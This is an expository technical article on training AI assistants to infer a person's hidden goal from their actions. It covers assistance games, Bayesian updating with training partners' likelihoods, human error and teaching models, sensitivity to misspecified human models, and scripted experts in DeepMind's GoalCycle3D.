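# Training agents on artificial partners to read the goals of real people

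## What the agent must infer, and from whom

Goal inference means working out from a person's actions which of several possible goals they are pursuing. Engineers want machines to do it because the right way to do many useful jobs depends on the user. For example, two households may put the same dishes in different cupboards, and a robot that unloads the dishwasher for both has to find out which cupboards each one uses. Writing a numerical reward for each household is tedious, and full demonstrations take up the user's time. An agent that could watch for a few seconds, infer the person's goal and then join in would need neither.

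The *assistant* is a program that must infer a goal from the behaviour of the *demonstrator*, the party that knows the goal. Researchers mostly train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. During training the demonstrator is nearly always another program. Afterwards a person takes its place, and it is far from clear that the assistant can infer a person's goal the way it inferred the program's.

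### Lemons or plums

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes an assistant trained at Google Brain on a game played on a small grid scattered with lemons and plums. In each round, one kind of fruit is right and the other is wrong, and only the demonstrator knows which. Either player can collect a fruit by walking onto it. The right kind earns both players a point, and the wrong kind loses them both a point. If the demonstrator steps left, towards a lemon, the assistant must decide whether to start collecting lemons.

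That depends on what else lies to the left. If a plum sits just behind the lemon, the step fits both goals and the assistant learns almost nothing from it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for the informative states, in which different goals call for different next actions. The paper's robots deliberately steer a person towards these states and identify the person's goal earlier and more accurately than robots following the baseline strategies.

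The agent must also decide when to act on what it has inferred. *MindZero* (2026) sets a similar problem, in which a helper must infer which two coloured blocks a person wants to put together. The helper will be too late to help if it waits until it is certain, but if it commits early, it may carry the wrong block and have to undo the work.

### Why a program plays the demonstrator

Agents train with artificial partners because training takes more episodes than people could practically play. Woodward and his co-authors updated their fruit-collecting agents 40,000 times, with 100 episodes (complete rounds of the game) per update, or four million episodes for each of the ten pairs they trained. A person who played one round every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 463 days to play enough rounds for one pair. Any change to the learning algorithm would require a new set of episodes.

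Recorded human play is scarce compared with simulated play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, gathered about 18,000 time steps of people playing together in each kitchen layout of a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that trained in a small population of other agents used 5 to 11 million steps each. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, had 18 recorded episodes from five people for their Minecraft building assistant.

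So something has to stand in for the person. It may be a *scripted partner*, a hand-written program that often receives the correct answer from the start; a *co-trained partner*, a learning agent that improves alongside the assistant; or a *human model*, a program that predicts or imitates what people do, usually based on a small data set like the ones above.

### Learning to adapt within one episode

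If lemons were always the right fruit, ordinary training would teach the assistant to collect lemons, and it would not need to look at the demonstrator. In *meta-training*, the goal changes from episode to episode, so the assistant can get high reward across episodes only by finding out the current goal and acting on it.

*Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes a one-dimensional version of the game, in which the mechanics are easiest to see. At the start of an episode, the program draws a task at random and wipes the assistant's memory. That memory is a recurrent network's hidden state, a list of numbers that the network rewrites at every step from the new observation and the old list. The network's weights stay fixed during the episode, so any change in behaviour must come through the memory. When the episode ends, the training algorithm adjusts the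 weights in the direction that would have raised the reward, and a new task begins.

Objects of two classes appear alternately at the two ends of a five-cell corridor, and the demonstrator loses a little reward each time it moves. After a million episodes, the demonstrator had learned to collect the first object if it was of the good class and to stand still if it was not, and the assistant had learned to infer from the lack of movement that the other class was the good one. The pair averaged 9.29 points per episode, compared with 5.99 for a demonstrator trained to play alone.

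The agent relies on memory to infer its partner's goal. In a grid game from their longer paper, Woodward and colleagues replaced the assistant's recurrent network with one without memory, and the new assistant wandered but never collected anything. Recent work often replaces the recurrent state with a transformer that rereads the whole history, and classifies the ability as *in-context reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as adapting to a new task from accumulated context without changing the parameters.

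Such an agent can be expected to act as if it held beliefs about the goal, because training on random tasks pushes it towards the behaviour that earns the highest average reward across them. That behaviour comes from weighing every possible task by its probability given the history so far. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on fourteen problems with known optimal solutions, ten about predicting the next observation and four about choosing between two gambling levers. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal Bayesian agent, but their internal states differed. An ideal predictor of coin flips needs only the number of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while the networks were probably in different states after some such sequences.

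Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found that standard recurrent agents can play near-optimally without forming a compact belief state. In tasks that required actively seeking information, the agents also played worse until the researchers added a module that learned to predict future observations and rewards.

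Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the Bayesian reading directly in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, using transformers trained on lever-pulling problems. In these problems, the order of past pulls and payouts should not affect a true Bayesian sampler's next choice. It consistently affected the transformers' choices, even where their scores closely tracked those of a standard Bayesian method.

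"As if" is therefore about as strong as the claim should be. It describes behavior on tasks like those used in training, and the evidence for it comes from levers, coin flips and similar puzzles in which nobody was trying to demonstrate anything to anyone else.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the hidden-goal problem its usual mathematical form, which most later authors call an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

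- a set of states $S$, which for the fruit game means the positions of players and fruit;
- a set of actions for the demonstrator and another for the assistant, written $a^D$ and $a^A$ for single moves;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^D, a^A)$ that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, with one goal parameter $\theta$ (lemons or plums) that only the demonstrator observes;
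- a reward $R(s, a^D, a^A; \theta)$ that both players receive;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The demonstrator's policy $\pi_D(a^D \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each move in a given state under a given goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_A(a^A \mid h)$ cannot depend on $\theta$, so it depends on the history $h$ of states and moves. Together they earn the expected shared return

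$$J(\pi_D, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a^D_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right].$$

Because the demonstrator and the assistant share a reward, the demonstrator gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, without a separate bonus for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the probabilities the assistant assigns to the possible goals, so the assistant can discard most of the history.

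Most training setups address an easier problem than finding that optimal pair. When the partner is a script or a human model, $\pi_D$ is fixed, and training searches for the assistant policy that maximises $J$ against it, called a best response in game theory. When the partner is co-trained, both policies change during training, and each becomes fitted to the other.

### Bayes' rule, and whose likelihood it uses

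Let $b_t(\theta)$ be the probability that the assistant gives to goal $\theta$ before the demonstrator's move at time $t$. After the move, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_D(a^D_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_D(a^D_t \mid s_t, \theta')\, b_t(\theta')}.$$

The term $\pi_D(a^D_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed move in state $s_t$ if $\theta$ were the goal. The assistant uses only this term to learn from the moves it watches.

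Suppose the training partner steps towards the fruit it wants 90 per cent of the time and towards the other 10 per cent of the time, and that lemons and plums start out equally likely. After two steps towards lemons, the probability that the partner wants lemons is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 99 per cent. If the assistant is instead helping a person who dithers, and who steps towards the right fruit only 60 per cent of the time, the same two steps make the probability of lemons only 69 per cent. An assistant that still uses the training partner's likelihoods will put it at nearly 99 per cent. A dithering person who wants plums will take two steps towards lemons 16 per cent of the time, so in about one round in six the assistant will be almost certain of the wrong fruit.

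Engineers who write the likelihood by hand often assume a *noisily rational* person, whose chance of choosing a move grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi_D(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the long-run value of the move under goal $\theta$. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the move with the highest $Q$.

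Inferring a person's goal can go wrong even when the person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a toy task in which a robot and a person build one of two block shapes. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, and one of two equally good moves for the second. A block at the side therefore favours the first shape by at most two to one, however rational the robot takes the person to be. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability of less than one third, that move cannot raise it to one half. The robot then finishes the second shape whatever the person does.

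The mistake in this example was the robot's, not the person's. The robot modeled the person as someone who builds as though alone, but a real user might choose a move partly for what it tells the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot read each move as a deliberate hint. Other researchers have objected that this makes the robot more sensitive to whether the person really is hinting. The two authors reply that the robot becomes easier to steer either way. They prove their optimality result for a restricted class of games.

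In meta-training, the assistant learns the likelihood from experience instead of being given a hand-written one. It sees only the training partner's moves, so the policy that earns the most reward is the one that best fits that partner's habits. The $\pi_D$ in its implicit version of Bayes' rule is therefore the training partner's, stored in the network's weights. This causes the problem in the corridor game above, where standing still meant "the other class". A person may stand still because they are reading the instructions, but nothing in training taught the assistant to doubt its interpretation, and its weights no longer change.

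### Games that hide no goal

Much of the evidence on how trained agents cope with people comes from games in which every player knows the goal. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, both players earn points for delivering onion soup and can see the whole kitchen. The agent has to infer its partner's next move, such as whether they will fetch a plate or an onion and which way they will go around the counter.

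*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposes the card game Hanabi as a benchmark. Each player sees every hand except their own, and the team tries to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5. Hints are limited, so good players ask why a teammate gave this hint and not another. They are inferring the teammate's intentions, but they already know the goal those intentions serve.

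Results from games such as Overcooked bear only indirectly on goal inference, because the agent is given the goal of making soup. If it misjudges its partner, it may block the way, but it is still working toward the right goal. If an assistant that must infer the goal concludes that a person wants lemons when they want plums, each step it carries out competently does harm by advancing the wrong goal.

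In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately to play Overcooked, each with copies of itself, and then paired them with one another. In one kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with each other. The researchers then trained again, still pairing each agent only with copies of itself, but starting episodes from states that mixed pairs had reached. The averages rose to 184 and 140.

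Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states and have little to do with incompatible strategies. That seems a little strong for the Coordination Ring kitchen, where the gap fell only from 118 points to 71, and they did not test with people. Still, their finding is a reason to be careful about treating a low Overcooked score as a failure to understand a partner. Their revised game is closer to a hidden-goal test because it can show the recipe to only one player, who in some kitchens has to convey it by cooking the dish.

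The known-goal games do measure well how much performance suffers when a partner behaves differently from the partners in training. The same shift makes the likelihood inaccurate in a hidden-goal task. This shift can happen in three ways.

One is human error. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by *self-play*, with copies of themselves as partners, come to expect near-perfect play. An assistant with that expectation takes a slip as a sign of what the person intends. The dithering fruit collector is an example.

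Another is *convention*, an arbitrary but consistent way of signalling or dividing work that helps only partners who share it. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a teammate's newest card was playable, which no human newcomer would guess. An assistant trained on such a private code will read meaning into moves that a person made for no particular reason, and may miss people's real signals.

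The last is a style of behaviour absent from training. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant can learn only from behaviours that emerged while it trained. A person might point out a lemon by walking up to it and stopping, even though no training partner ever did so. A robot with an explicit human model would assign that move a low probability under every goal, and on Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's account it would typically lose confidence and hold back. Meta-training builds in no such caution, so the network updates its memory on the unfamiliar move as it would on any other and picks a fruit.

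## How human demonstrations differ from a script's

A scripted demonstrator usually knows the right answer and goes straight to it. A person with the same goal may press the wrong key, misjudge how a control works, take a particular route out of habit, or make a detour to show which object they mean. These behaviors harm goal inference in different ways, so anyone choosing a training partner needs to know which to expect. Random slips mostly make the assistant overconfident. Consistent deviations can lead it to infer the wrong goal, and watching for longer then makes the inference worse.

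### Random slips

The standard model of human error is the noisily rational model from the previous section, usually called *Boltzmann rationality*. In it, a person chooses a move with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. If there are only two moves and their values differ by $\Delta$, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$.

The formula captures how people avoid large mistakes more reliably than small ones. Suppose someone picks the better of two moves 70 per cent of the time when the worse one scores one point less. With the same $\beta$, they will pick the better one 93 per cent of the time when the worse one scores three points less.

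People also seem to interpret one another's actions roughly as the formula implies. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed participants animations of a human and a robot working together to fetch one of four coloured gems, and asked them at several points which gems the pair might be after. A program that used Boltzmann probabilities to update its estimates after each move gave answers that correlated at 0.925 with the average judgement of participants who saw only the actions. Because the researchers composed the animations with a planner and edited some by hand, the result is not evidence of how people choose their own moves.

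### A worked example

In the fruit game, lemons and plums start out equally likely to be the goal. The training partner steps towards the goal fruit 95 per cent of the time, and the person who later replaces it does so 70 per cent of the time. Under an *independence assumption*, earlier steps carry no information about the next one once the goal and the current state are given. Each step towards lemons then multiplies the odds on lemons by 19 (0.95/0.05) for the training partner, but only by about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) for the person. Each step towards plums divides the odds by the same number.

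| Steps observed | What the assistant concludes about lemons | What it should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One towards lemons | 19 to 1 (95%) | 2.3 to 1 (70%) |
| Two towards lemons | 361 to 1 (99.7%) | 5.4 to 1 (84%) |
| Two towards lemons, one towards plums | 19 to 1 (95%) | 2.3 to 1 (70%) |

The last row is troubling because the assistant is still 95 per cent sure after a step in the wrong direction, which ought to leave it in some doubt. It has seen few such cases in training, where the partner produces a two-to-one split in only 14 per cent of three-step sequences. The person produces such a split in 63 per cent of sequences, and in three out of ten of those, two of the three steps point to the wrong fruit.

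Both columns favour lemons, so the wrong slip rate changes how soon the assistant acts on its best guess, but not the guess itself. If the right fruit earned one point and the wrong one lost four, collecting would gain points on average only when the assistant was more than 80 per cent sure. After the three steps in the last row, the assistant with the wrong slip rate would start collecting when it should have waited.

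Engineers can easily correct this by making the script slip about as often as people do, although a single slip rate may be too crude. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so a person can be reliable in some states and erratic in others. This can change the assistant's best guess about the person's goal as well as its confidence in that guess. Suppose a person takes two steps towards lemons in a confusing spot, where they go the right way only 60 per cent of the time, and one step towards plums in an easy spot, where they go the right way 90 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes one slip rate everywhere will favour lemons, but the correct odds are 4 to 1 in favour of plums.

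### Habits and preferred routes

The independence assumption fails when people repeat themselves. Suppose each person always turns the same way at a certain corner, and 70 per cent of people who want lemons turn left, compared with 30 per cent of people who want plums. The first left turn makes the odds on lemons 7 to 3, and later left turns add no evidence. An assistant that treats the turns as independent multiplies the odds each time and reaches almost 13 to 1 after three left turns, even though its estimates of average behaviour are exactly right.

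*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) identifies this as the main weakness of Boltzmann rationality. In its example, a commuter can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. With the destination and route lengths fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

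Their alternative is to assume that a person draws a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every state, and then sticks to it:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. Policies with higher expected return are more probable, but each observed action shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced it. After a person takes route A for four days, the model predicts route A. In Overcooked, the model predicted people's moves much better than Boltzmann rationality did.

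Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the reward function, so it only had to learn the person's habits. An assistant that must also infer the goal faces a harder problem, because a run of left turns may come from a habit or from a goal that lies to the left. Laidlaw and Dragan hope their model will also improve reward inference, but they did not test this.

Recordings of the same demonstrator pursuing each goal make the two explanations easier to separate. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Going east first is an efficient start to both trips, so a program that assumes efficient routes can't tell from it which trip the person is making. But this person always walks to the shop through a park to the north. An observer who knew that and saw them set off east would conclude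 that they were going to work.

Elhadad and colleagues built a version of this on a small grid, with an artificial demonstrator that went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. They gave each program only the first 20 to 40 per cent of a path. A program that compared the path with policies learned from reward did no better than guessing. Programs trained to imitate the demonstrator's earlier trips to each goal identified the goal every time.

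The advantage depends on how the demonstrator behaves. In a test with six possible goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, the researchers made the demonstrator add pointless turns. A program trained by *behaviour cloning*, which learns to predict the next action from recorded play, scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the reward-based program scored 0.57. When the demonstrator took the shortest path, the reward-based program did better, scoring 0.87 against 0.79. The behaviour-cloning programs had also learned from the same demonstrator they were later tested on. They would probably infer the wrong goal for a new user who avoids the park.

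### False beliefs about how the world works

Some consistent errors come from a mistaken idea of what an action will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as someone who acts sensibly in an imaginary world. The person still chooses moves by the Boltzmann formula, but works out the value of each one with the wrong physics:

$$Q(s, a; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}(\cdot \mid s, a)}\big[R(s, a, s'; \theta) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

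Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\hat{T}$ gives the probabilities that the person assigns to possible next states, which may differ from the real probabilities.

Their method has two stages. A person first performs tasks whose goals the program is given, and the program searches for the $\hat{T}$ under which the person's actions would have made the most sense. It then uses that $\hat{T}$ to interpret actions when it is not given the goal. The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one, the program could explain any action by assuming the person thought it led straight to the goal.

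The researchers tried this on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The physics of a slower version of the game best explained their play. To assist them, the program worked out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

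That is good evidence that people act on false beliefs, but weaker evidence that the program identified exactly which ones. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped regardless of what the players believed. The program was inferring the next position a player wanted, not which landing site they were aiming for.

Reddy and colleagues tested goal inference only on simulated users, who moved around a grid with scrambled controls. A standard method that assumed the users understood the controls failed to learn what they wanted. The same method learned accurate rewards when it was given the users' beliefs about the controls, as estimated in the first stage. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which again suggests that it is hard to separate what people want from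 the mistakes they make.

In the Lunar Lander study, the researchers assisted each player with a model fitted to the earlier players, and fitting a model to the player's own data later gave the same result. This is encouraging for designers of training partners, because if a mistake is that widely shared, they could build it into a script.

People's planning can also be biased in ways unrelated to physics. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were too optimistic, overestimated their control over chance events, feared losses too much or looked only a few steps ahead. When a program assumed these people's errors were random, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon.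 The program assumes that they considered both, and infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much.

In many cases, the program did much better with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength than with the Boltzmann assumption. It could also learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers behaved almost identically whichever of four preferences they had, so the program learned almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers did not. Watching the most short-sighted drivers removed about half of the program's uncertainty. The people in these results were simulated, and the program knew their bias. A real person has a mixture of biases, and the assistant isn't told what they are.

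### Deliberate teaching

People also change their behaviour when they know someone is trying to learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments first presented in 2016. In one, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and half for showing a partner where it was. Those showing a partner approached the goal along the path that best ruled out the other two 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 times for the other group, even though reaching the goal by any path would have revealed it.

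The researchers explain this with a demonstrator who imagines an observer applying Bayes' rule. If $b(\theta \mid j)$ is the probability that the observer would give to goal $\theta$ after seeing path $j$, then a teacher chooses paths according to

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid \theta) \propto b(\theta \mid j)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger preference for the clearest path. The model also predicts that teachers will loop back and repeat a revealing move if extra steps cost little. It did not predict everything people did. When the goal lay in the far corner, some participants took a zigzag path, possibly to suggest a straight diagonal line.

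In a second experiment, tiles of three colours could each be safe or harmful. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were teaching walked across several safe colours and looped between them. A script that takes the shortest path never loops, so an assistant trained with it has no experience of looping as a signal. But looping does not necessarily confuse an observer, since a standard reward-learning algorithm built on the assumption that people were only doing the task learned more from the teachers than from the people it was designed for.

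Artificial demonstrators can also learn to teach. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in any of 35 ways. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. A naive teacher moves the blue block to the green one, which also leaves it near the red one. A better teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

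To encourage clear demonstrations, the researchers gave the teacher an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its finished movement. When one arrangement could satisfy two goals, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64 per cent of the time, and the trained teacher's 9 per cent. The learner could receive the same kind of reward for its own movements. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary learner watching a naive teacher inferred the right goal 30.9 per cent of the time. Changing only the teacher raised this to 49.6 per cent, changing only the learner to 61.3 per cent, and changing both to 69.2 per cent. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, changing both made much less difference, raising accuracy from 75.3 to 84.7 per cent.

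No people took part, so these figures measure how much clear demonstrations help a learner, not whether people would provide them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the improved learner "pragmatic", a word that usually means expecting the other party to teach, but this learner had no model of its teacher. It interpreted demonstrations by inferring which goal would have made it act that way itself, and the extra reward made its own behaviour differ more from goal to goal. That would explain why it did so well even with a teacher that was not trying to teach.

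Expecting to be taught is riskier. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person walk along a pavement and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who is not teaching might choose the pavement even if walking on the grass were allowed, so if both answers were equally likely at first, the odds that it is forbidden should rise only to 2 to 1. A robot that expects teaching assumes the person would have walked on the grass if that were allowed, and becomes certain that it is forbidden.

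Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let $D_T$ be a demonstrator who teaches and $D_L$ a literal one who simply does the task, and let $A_T$ and $A_L$ be the assistants that expect each of them. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then

$$U(D_T, A_T) \ge U(D_T, A_L) \ge U(D_L, A_L) \ge U(D_L, A_T).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each assistant is the best possible response to the demonstrator it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal assistant as a non-teacher does. So a pair never earns less when the assistant mistakes a teacher for someone doing the task than when it makes the opposite mistake.

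Data from real people gave even stronger support to the literal assistant. Milli and Dragan used the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, and the literal assistant did at least as well even with people who were trying to teach. This is partly because people vary. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the assistant that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, still higher than the literal assistant's. So people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways, which nobody has identified. This is a serious problem for Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proposal that robots should read each move as a deliberate hint, at least until someone tests the proposal with a varied group of users.

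### When a small modelling error matters

Every assistant's model of people will be somewhat wrong, and Bayes' rule shows where that does harm. With two goals, the odds after a series of moves are the starting odds multiplied by

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t, \theta_1)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t, \theta_2)}.$$

The odds between two goals depend only on how likely each move is under one goal relative to the other. If people pause more often than the model predicts, but equally often under both goals, the error cancels. But an error about a move that distinguishes the goals affects the odds each time someone makes that move.

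The ratios are most sensitive to the model's errors when it gives a move a probability near zero. Suppose people step the wrong way 1 per cent of the time, but the model sets the rate at 0.1 per cent. The two figures differ by less than one percentage point, but a single wrong step now shifts the odds by a factor of 999 instead of 99. If the model's demonstrator never makes a mistake, as with a script that always takes the shortest path, one wrong step gives the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

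Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the question more formally, for goals described by continuous numbers. They first show that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose goal the observer would get badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because this person behaves exactly as the model predicts except under one particular goal, when they are unusually fond of the actions that the observer happened to record.

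Their second result rules out such people by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with the goal. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as the goal parameter rises, it must not become attractive again. The expected error in the inferred goal $\tilde{\theta}$ then has a limit proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_D)\big].$$

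In this formula, $\theta^*$ is the true goal, $\pi_D$ is the person's real behaviour and $\tilde{\pi}_D$ is the assumed model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities under $\pi_D$ and $\tilde{\pi}_D$ differ in the states the person visits, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. The assumption can fail in ordinary settings, such as the paper's three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the goal parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between.

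The researchers also tried Lunar Lander with an unknown landing site. They trained a policy to imitate ten people, treated that policy as the true human, and moved the assumed model towards it in stages. The error in the inferred site shrank as the model improved, with no sudden failures. This result is reassuring about gradual improvement but is weaker evidence about an assistant that has to act early. The bound describes the average error of a single best estimate, not how confident an assistant should be after three steps, and some of the paper's lander experiments gave the program 10,000 observations at a time. The result is also weaker evidence about a choice between lemons and plums, which has no smooth parameter.

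A model that predicts people's moves more accurately does not always infer their goals more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine invented observations. Their example is a little artificial, since one goal is twice as common in the data as the other while the program assumes that both are equally likely, and the worse predictor infers goals better because its error happens to offset that assumption. But the same reversal can occur without this coincidence, because people spend much of their time on moves that would serve any goal. A model can score well by predicting those moves while misjudging the few from which an assistant could infer what the person wants.

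## Training with scripted experts in 3D worlds

A script with the goal written into it is the easiest training partner to build. A team at Google DeepMind used one in a simulated 3D landscape, where an agent had to watch a scripted expert, infer a hidden rule from its movements and keep using the rule after the expert had gone. The team described the work in a long preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and in a shorter Nature Communications paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The team uses "cultural transmission" to mean gaining knowledge by watching someone, and retaining it.

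### A hidden order of spheres

The game, GoalCycle3D, takes place on a square plot of bumpy ground with obstacles. At the start of each episode, the program scatters coloured spheres over the plot and randomly picks a secret order in which to visit them. A player earns a point for the first sphere it enters and another for each sphere that comes next in the order. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses a point and continues as if that sphere had been its first. The order is a loop, so a player that knows it can keep scoring until the episode ends after 1,800 time steps.

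With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ different loops, because it makes no difference where a loop starts. The secret order also pays when a player goes round it backwards, so a player who picks a loop at random has a chance of

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

of being right. That is one in three with four spheres, one in twelve with five and one in sixty with six.

The expert is a hand-written bot that receives the order from the program and uses the game engine's route-finding software to travel from sphere to sphere. The agent doesn't receive the order. It senses its surroundings through a grid of simulated laser beams, which detect what they hit, how far away it is and, for a sphere, its colour. The agent's network also receives the reward from the previous step.

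The two players in the fruit game shared a reward. In GoalCycle3D, the agent collects its own points and does nothing for the bot, so the task tests whether an agent can read a demonstrator's goals, but not whether it can help the demonstrator.

### Ignoring, following and remembering

The researchers score an agent by comparing its results in three versions of a task. The expert stays for the whole episode in one, disappears halfway through in another, and never appears in the third. If $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ are the agent's scores in these versions and $E$ is the expert's own score, the cultural transmission metric is

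$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

An agent that ignores the expert scores about the same in all three versions, so its metric is close to 0. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores $E$ when the expert stays, half of $E$ when it leaves halfway, and about 0 alone, so its metric is $1.5E/2E = 0.75$. An agent that follows the expert and keeps going after it leaves scores $E$ whether the expert stays or leaves halfway, which gives a metric of 1.

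The number is easy to misread because different behaviors can produce the same value. An agent that quickly finds the order by itself also gets 0, however many points it earns. An agent that follows perfectly but has no memory gets 0.75, and so does one that earns three quarters of the expert's score in both of the first two versions.

### What each training ingredient does

The final agent's training combined five ingredients, and the researchers removed them in turn to see which mattered. They tested the first four in nearly empty worlds with five spheres, training each version ten times from different random starting points.

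**Memory** is a recurrent network with 512 units that works like the one in the fruit-collecting assistant. When the researchers replaced it with a network of the same size without recurrent connections, the agent scored zero.

The agents needed an expert to learn the task. Those that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because they lost points for wrong spheres and their more or less random exploration never revealed that there was a correct order.

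**The attention loss** is an extra training objective that rewards the network for predicting where the expert is relative to the agent. The simulator supplies the true position, but only during training. Without this objective, the agent treated the expert as background noise and again scored nothing. The researchers later searched the agents' memories for units whose activity indicated whether the expert was present. They found such units in agents trained with the attention loss, but none in the agent trained without it.

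**Expert dropout** makes the expert disappear and reappear at random during an episode. For the final agent, the chance of a switch at each step ranged from 2 in 1,800 to 40 in 1,800, or about 2 to 40 switches per episode. Agents trained with an expert that was always present learned faster at first, but they came to depend on it and could not continue the task after it disappeared.

**Automatic domain randomisation** adjusts task difficulty to the agent's progress. It controls seven settings, including world size, obstacle density and bot speed. It widens a setting's range when the metric rises above 0.85 and narrows it when the metric falls below 0.75. An agent that faced the hardest settings from the beginning hardly learned. Another, trained throughout on tasks sampled evenly from the whole range, reached only about half the final agent's metric in complex worlds.

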